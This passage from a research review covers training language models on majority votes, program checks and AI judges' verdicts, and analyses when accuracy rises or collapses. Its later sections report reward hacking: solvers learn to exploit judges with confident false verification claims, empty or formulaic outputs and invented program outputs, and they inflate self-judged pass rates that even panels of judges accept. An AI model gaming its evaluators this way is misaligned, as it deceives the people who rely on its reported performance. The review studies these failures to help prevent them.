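$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared effect, and *G* is smaller when the model starts out more confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. A model that is confident enough from the start never collapses in this theory, however many problems it practises on.

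Simulations matched the formula well, but they simulated the same simplified system that the formula describes. Ding also trained a small neural network to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. A version designed to have no shared direction never collapsed, and adding a shared direction back made it collapse, which supports the mechanism. But predictions from the network's initial state were right only 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern took over.

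Wilson and colleagues found almost no shared direction in vote errors, but they looked at early updates, so their finding and Ding's account can both be right. Unrelated errors cancel at first, but a very small initial shared error can still grow over a long training run. Nobody has yet measured Ding's mechanism in a full-sized language model.

### Checking the votes with a program

Some remedies use only the votes. Wang and colleagues weaken updates on problems where the votes are divided, since another set of sampled answers might have produced a different majority. Their method did at least as well as the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. It can't correct a wrong answer that the model usually gives, and the two runs that collapsed on AIME 2025 under TTRL also collapsed under the new method.

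Lin and colleagues use the flip rate to reduce rewards while votes are unstable, give small rewards to common minority answers, and skip some updates on problems that were once contested but have since settled. This raised average accuracy on four tests from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

Liao and colleagues add evidence from outside the vote. A second language model translates each solution into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution gets five votes instead of one. If one of the two 27-dollar solutions passes this check and no other solution does, 27 wins by six votes to three.

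The check mainly catches calculation errors. A faithful translation of the 25-dollar solution would also give 25 and pass. To catch that mistake, the checker would have to use the problem itself to account for the whole packs, as any other judge would. A small checker, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, was right only 73% of the time, which is probably why giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than discarding the rest.

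Training on checked votes beat plain TTRL in all 15 comparisons, across five models and three tests. Each model gained between 1.5 and 2.9 points on average. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 17.1% on AIME 2024 and from 61.6% to 63.3% on MATH-500, so the benefit isn't confined to Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME with checked training, but a checked vote among 16 answers scored the same without training. The untrained checked vote was slightly ahead on AMC (51.5% against 50.9%), while the trained model was ahead on MATH-500 (74.6% against 65.5%). As with plain TTRL, the gain over voting appears on MATH-500, where Qwen's results are hardest to interpret.

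The largest improvement came on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. A small Qwen model solved 52.1% of them before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after training with votes checked by a logic program. On these puzzles, the program could test an answer against the puzzle's conditions, which gives much stronger evidence than repeating a calculation.

### Learning from an answer that several models produce

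*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* replaces the vote of one model with an answer that draws on three. Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B solve a problem in random order, each reading the earlier solutions before writing its own. The last solution becomes the reference. Each earlier solution receives a peer-prediction score, *r*, which measures how much it helps the model that wrote it predict the reference. The solution's training weight is 1/(1 + e^(*r*/3)), so a score of 3 gives a weight of 0.27 and a score of −3 gives 0.73. This weighting is meant to change a model less when its solution already fits the reference.

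Average accuracy across the three models rose by 3.0 points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on MATH-500 problems with whole-number answers, and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. All three models improved, so the gains are not limited to Qwen. The paper reports that neither self-consistency nor ordinary training on majority answers explains the gains. However, they are small and level off with repeated training.

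The paper attributes the gains to larger updates that pull a model that disagrees with the reference toward the group's answer. This explanation is doubtful, because the training formula makes each model more likely to repeat its own solution, not the reference. If the reference answer is 27 dollars and a model has answered 25, the low score gives the model's 25-dollar solution more weight in training. The improvement may come instead from training each model on solutions it wrote after reading the other models' work, including its final ones.

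## Training a model on a judge's verdicts

When most solutions to the pencil problem end in 25 dollars, a majority reward goes to the wrong answer. Training can instead give the reward of 1 to each solution a judge accepts, even if its answer is in the minority. The rest of the training stays the same. If the judge accounts for pencils being sold in packs, the two 27-dollar solutions become more likely and the three 25-dollar ones less likely.

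### How discrimination sets the learning signal

The probability that a correct solution earns the reward is the judge's true positive rate (TPR), and the probability that a wrong one does is the judge's false positive rate (FPR). The average advantage of being correct is therefore TPR − FPR, the judge's discrimination.

GRPO, a common training method, also divides the rewards for each problem by their standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the solutions to a problem, the advantage becomes

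$$\frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

An imperfect judge weakens the signal most on hard problems. If the solver gets a problem right half the time, the signal strength is 2 with a perfect judge and 1.22 with a judge that has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, so the signal is 61% as strong. If the solver gets the problem right only 1% of the time, the same judge's signal is 13% as strong as a perfect judge's.

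Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Rate or Fate?* to work out where training ends up if the error rates never change. The share of wrong solutions shrinks toward zero if discrimination is positive, only drifts if it is zero, and grows until wrong solutions dominate if it is negative. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, the direction of learning reversed at about zero discrimination, as predicted.

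In this theory, the judge's errors change how fast the model learns but not what it eventually learns. Rad and colleagues estimate that a discrimination of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. That is about right while half of the solutions are wrong, but their equations imply a much larger slowdown later. Late in training, taking ten times as many steps reduces the share of wrong solutions 100-fold with a perfect judge, but only 10-fold with a judge that rejects some correct solutions.

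Real training runs also stop before the theoretical end point. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the discrimination was still 0.4. Many training methods also penalise the solver for moving far from its original behaviour, and a weaker signal can then leave accuracy lower however long training continues.

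### Errors that the solver can learn to trigger

The theory assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong solution. Suppose instead that 20% of a solver's solutions are correct, 75% are ordinary wrong solutions, and 5% are wrong but end by confidently claiming to have checked the result. The judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions, 20% of the ordinary wrong ones and 95% of the confident wrong ones. Its FPR is 0.25 and its discrimination is 0.65, which looks good.

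The table shows what happens if each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of solution by *e* raised to its average reward, and then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Rounds of training | Solutions correct | Solutions accepted | FPR | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 38% | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 72% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 47% | 93% | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 60 | 17% | 94% | 0.95 | −0.05 |

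At first, correct solutions replace the ordinary wrong ones. By round 7, nearly all the remaining wrong solutions are the confident kind, so the FPR has risen to match the TPR. After that, the confident wrong solutions slowly replace the correct ones, while the acceptance rate keeps rising. The judge stays the same throughout, so its FPR rises only because the solver's mistakes change.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on long sums of decimal numbers and built specific errors into the program that checked the answers. With a correct checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors only delayed learning, as did some systematic rejections of correct answers. When the checker rejected everything written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

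False acceptances were more dangerous. Accuracy was 85.6% with the correct checker, but it levelled off at 64% with a checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python". The solver still did the sums properly under the "Certainly" checker, but under the "python" checker it wrote code-like text followed by an invented output.

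Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by two properties of a trigger: how common it is before training, and whether solutions that contain it are more or less accurate than average. Rewarding a common trigger leads to collapse if those solutions are less accurate, and usually to a plateau if they are more accurate. A rare trigger found in less accurate solutions tends to disappear. The initial error rate measures neither property. In one comparison, one checker accepted answers close to the correct one on either side, while another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, probably because it taught the model to over- or underestimate.

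Some false acceptances are hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming problems whose tests miss some bugs. The share of reward that went to wrong programs did not grow in any of three model families, presumably because a solver can't easily tell which bugs the tests miss.

Language-model judges seem to have weaknesses that are easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a judge that tended to accept any response that opened like typical reasoning. After the run, 94% of the solver's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

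### A solver that learned to convince its judge

Zhou studied the case in which one model is both solver and judge. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K problems. The solver had to put its answer and a short explanation into a fixed data format, with its usual long reasoning switched off. This held its accuracy down to about 21%, although the same model solves 93% of these problems when it can reason. Each round of training had three steps:

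1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model scored every answer without a reference answer.
3. Where it had accepted one answer and rejected another, training made the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one.

To check whether the answers were improving, Zhou compared them with the answer key on 1,319 separate test problems. Neither the solver nor the judge saw this key, and the rewards didn't depend on it. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. After three more rounds, measured on a smaller sample, the pass rate was near 90% and accuracy was about the same.

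If *a* is the solver's accuracy, the judge's pass rate is *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR. Subtracting *a* gives the gap between the judge's report and the truth:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

Before training, the judge accepted 96% of correct solutions and 65% of incorrect ones, so the gap was already 51 points. Training raised it to about 74 points. Most of the final gap therefore came from the judge's initial leniency, and the solver's learning added the other 23 points.

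The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so it is at most 1 − *a*. This ceiling mostly follows from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, though Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction. How close the gap came to the ceiling is more informative.

| Solver and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
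| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, harder variants of GSM8K, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

With reasoning on, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers to accept.

The judge's initial discrimination was 0.31, so the theory with fixed error rates predicts slow improvement, but the model did not improve. One reason is that the training pairs contained little information about correctness. Based on the test-set figures, only about 28% of the accepted answers were correct and 97% of the rejected ones were wrong, so in most pairs the model was probably learning to prefer one wrong answer to another.

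As a control, Zhou kept the same procedure but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts. But even with rewards from the answer key, accuracy rose by only about 3 points. The solver had little chance to improve at mathematics in this set-up, so its flat accuracy under the judge's rewards is weaker evidence against training on a judge's verdicts than the inflated pass rate is.

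### Other judges and panels

If the solver had learned only its own judge's quirks, other judges would have caught the new mistakes. Zhou had four other judges mark the same answers. The table gives results from one run. The panel accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Correct answers accepted, before → after training |
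|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the solver itself) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Panel of three | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

The new mistakes clearly fooled the larger Qwen models and Gemma as well. The evidence from Llama is weaker because more than half of the fall in its discrimination, from 0.27 to 0.08, came from rejecting more correct answers. About half of the panel's fall had the same cause.

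Using the panel of three judges as the reward did not help. In three runs, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and true accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Training against three judges at once seems to have produced mistakes that are persuasive to judges in general.

Zhou shows why a different voting rule would not solve this. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges' remaining errors are independent. Then making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the error rate under any voting rule in which an extra approval never counts against an answer. These rules include majority vote, unanimity and any threshold between them. A panel can avoid this problem only if at least one judge checks something other than plausibility.

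### Rewarding a match with the judge's own answer

A judge that commits to its own answer first is much harder to fool, and Zhou also used such a judge to set the reward. Qwen3-4B solved each problem without seeing the solver's answer, and the solver earned the reward only if the two answers matched. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the pass rate no longer rose above the solver's true accuracy.

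True accuracy stayed flat here too. The judge in this experiment is effectively an answer key that is 93% correct, produced by the same model with its reasoning switched on. Such a key is useful when the solver is deliberately handicapped, but the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to solve problems too hard for its judge.

Zhou repeated the original experiment with Gemma-3-12B as solver and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% while accuracy stayed near 24%. The share of outputs that hit the length limit in those runs rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly. All five runs used the same procedure and differed only in their random choices, so one clean run is poor evidence that a judge is safe to train against. When the reward came from Qwen3-4B's blind solutions instead, none of three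 Gemma runs showed any inflation.

These experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters, easy mathematics, and a format that kept accuracy artificially low, but the low accuracy matters more than the format. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs with its normal reasoning, 30% of them were right. Before any training, the share it passed when judging its own programs was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share that were right. Problems at the edge of a model's ability would leave similar room for inflated pass rates, but Zhou did not run self-play training on such problems under ordinary conditions.

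### Models that reward themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, reported an early success with chat responses. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 requests and responses written by people, and on 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the judging examples, but they kept only those that agreed with human rankings. Llama 2 then wrote four responses to each new request, scored each three times, and was trained on pairs of its best and worst responses. The researchers ran this process twice, with the updated model as the judge the second time.

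After training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The researchers' own blind ratings also favored the new responses. The model became slightly better at judging, with its agreement with human rankings of response pairs rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its responses more than doubled in length, and judges tend to prefer longer responses. People may well have preferred the new responses, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

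*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a follow-up called Meta-Rewarding, which adds a third role in which the model grades its own judgments. This is meant to improve the judge, because a judge that never improves gives less and less useful feedback, and the solver learns to exploit it.

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, got better results in mathematics with a method they later called RLSR, reinforcement learning from self reward. Their first task was Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, for example, 7 × 3 − 2 works. Checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. Qwen2.5-7B was the solver, and a fixed copy of it was the judge. The judge saw only the final answer, so the solver couldn't influence the verdict with an explanation.

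Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge. The solver exploited three of them, and its true performance suffered. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the solver improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked its answers. The reward used no reference answers, but the researchers had revised the prompt several times to reduce false acceptances, and they used a program to see which versions failed. Someone without such a program would have had trouble telling the good prompt from the three bad ones.

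They then trained the solver on about 9,000 integration problems that a model had generated, and tested it on the 20 problems of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam. People checked the solver's answers, so the results below don't depend on the judge.

| Solver | Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | about 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning | GPT-4o | 50% | 67% |

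GPT-4o scored only 42% on this exam, so a judge can help a solver that is better at the task than the judge is. Integration suits this kind of training because anyone can check an answer by differentiating it, which is usually easier than integrating. The exam has 20 problems, and the two gains amount to fewer than two problems and just over three, so their size is uncertain. On an easier set of integrals, the judge's FPR rose slowly during training, although the solver kept improving.

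### A judge trained by experts

For proofs there is no answer to compare and no quick check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained the judge before they used it as a reward. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of these proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The judge learned to list a proof's problems and give a score *s*′, and it earned more the closer it came to the expert's score *s*:

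$$\text{reward} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Under this reward, a judge that gives 0 to a proof deserving 0 earns full marks even if every error it lists is invented. So mathematicians also scored the judge's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed errors exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. The true improvement in quality may be smaller, because the judge was trained to raise the meta-verifier's marks.

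The solver learned from the judge in turn. It wrote a proof and then an assessment of that proof, and it earned

$$0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times \text{accuracy of its own score} \times \text{quality of its criticism}$$

The solver earns a reward of 0 for a fatally flawed proof that it rates as perfect, 0.24 for such a proof if it describes the flaws accurately, and 1 for a complete proof with an accurate assessment. Before this training, the solver tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws.

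As the solver improved, its mistakes became harder to detect, so the judge needed new labelled proofs to train on. In the last two rounds, the models produced these labels without human help. The judge read each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every error it reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these errors, and full marks if it confirmed none. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts. However, if the judge missed a flaw on every reading, the proof would still receive full marks, and training on that label would teach the judge to keep missing the flaw.

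Mathematicians graded the final model's best competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. These results are much stronger evidence than the scores from the model's own judge, which Shao and colleagues used for some other comparisons. But they don't show how much the judge's reward contributed, because the model also searched heavily. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 readings of each proof, then refined the best proofs over up to 16 rounds.

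### Where calibration matters

The solver's reward can also be the judge's confidence that a solution is correct, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the judge's calibration then makes no difference when comparing solutions to the same problem. If a judge rates every correct solution at 99% and every wrong one at 90%, the standardised rewards are the same as if it had rated them at 100% and 0%.

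Calibration matters when decisions depend on the judge's stated probabilities. Suppose that accepting a wrong solution does three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. If a solution is correct with probability *c*, accepting it does less harm on average than rejecting it when 3(1 − *c*) < *c*, so the threshold should be 75%. That threshold is right only if 75% of the solutions the judge rates at 75% are correct. Calibration also matters when weighting examples from different problems. An accepted solution with a 92% chance of being correct should have more influence than one with a 43% chance, but an overconfident judge would score them alike.

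Deciding when to stop training is the hardest of these uses. A calibrated judge's average confidence equals the solver's accuracy, so training could stop when that average no longer rises. But training changes the solutions, so a judge that was calibrated at the start may not stay calibrated. In Zhou's main experiment, the pass rate kept rising while accuracy did not change.

A model can learn calibration from the right reward. One method, RLCR, takes the usual reward for a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between the model's stated confidence *c* and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is

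$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

which is smallest when *c* = *p*. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 on average by saying 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty. RLCR needs an answer key to know which answers are correct.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, adapted the idea to chat responses, which have no answer key. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote a response and predicted the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give the response for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. Training alternated between two phases. One rewarded the model for good responses and accurate predictions. The other taught it GPT-5.4's actual scores directly, without changing the response.

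The model's agreement with GPT-5.4 rose from 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means perfect prediction. An adapted version of RLCR reached 0.68. The new method used 160 different requests, about a thirtieth as many as RLCR, but GPT-5.4 scored new responses to them in each of 15 rounds, so it gave far more than 160 sets of scores. Agreement also improved when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the scoring.

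Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability was largely present before training. The initial 0.63 is only partial evidence for that, because most of GPT-5.4's scores were in the middle of the range, so a model could do fairly well by always predicting a middling score. More importantly for training, the model learned to predict GPT-5.4's opinion. If GPT-5.4 would accept the 25-dollar answer, the best prediction is a high score, whether or not the answer is correct. Such lightweight calibration could help decide when to ask a stronger judge, but it can't measure how often that judge is wrong.

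### When true accuracy improved

Training a model on a judge's verdicts raised its true accuracy when the judge could check an answer without relying on how convincing it looked. In Countdown, the judge could redo the arithmetic, and with integrals it could differentiate the answer. Even then, a vague prompt was enough to spoil the result. No such check exists for proofs, and the successful system there relied on experts' scores for both the proofs and the criticisms, and kept retraining the judge on the solver's newer proofs.

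The judge's score rose without a rise in accuracy when the judge marked answers without working out its own, and most of those answers were wrong. Yuan and colleagues' model lost accuracy in mathematics despite having human judging data, probably because the data concerned which responses people prefer. Adding more judges did not make up for this in Zhou's experiments. A stronger judge may help, since GPT-4o resisted exploitation better than Qwen2.5-7B. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the solver worse and judges that were at least 92% accurate made it better. Those judges had reference answers, so the cut-offs may not apply without them.

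A reward that tracks correctness is not enough either. Accuracy barely changed when the reward came from Zhou's blind-solving judge, or even from the real answer key. The solver must sometimes find a correct solution for training to reinforce, and training must be able to make such solutions more common.

An unreliable judge can remain useful if training occasionally uses a correct checker. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one on one training step in ten prevented most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required one step in two. Monitoring the judge takes fewer labels, and Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring its error rates on the solver's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. In the worked example with confident wrong solutions, accuracy peaked just as discrimination reached zero, while the acceptance rate showed no sign of a problem. For a judge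 with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, labeling 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions from the current solver would measure discrimination to within about 0.11, which is precise enough to detect most of its fall before accuracy starts to drop.
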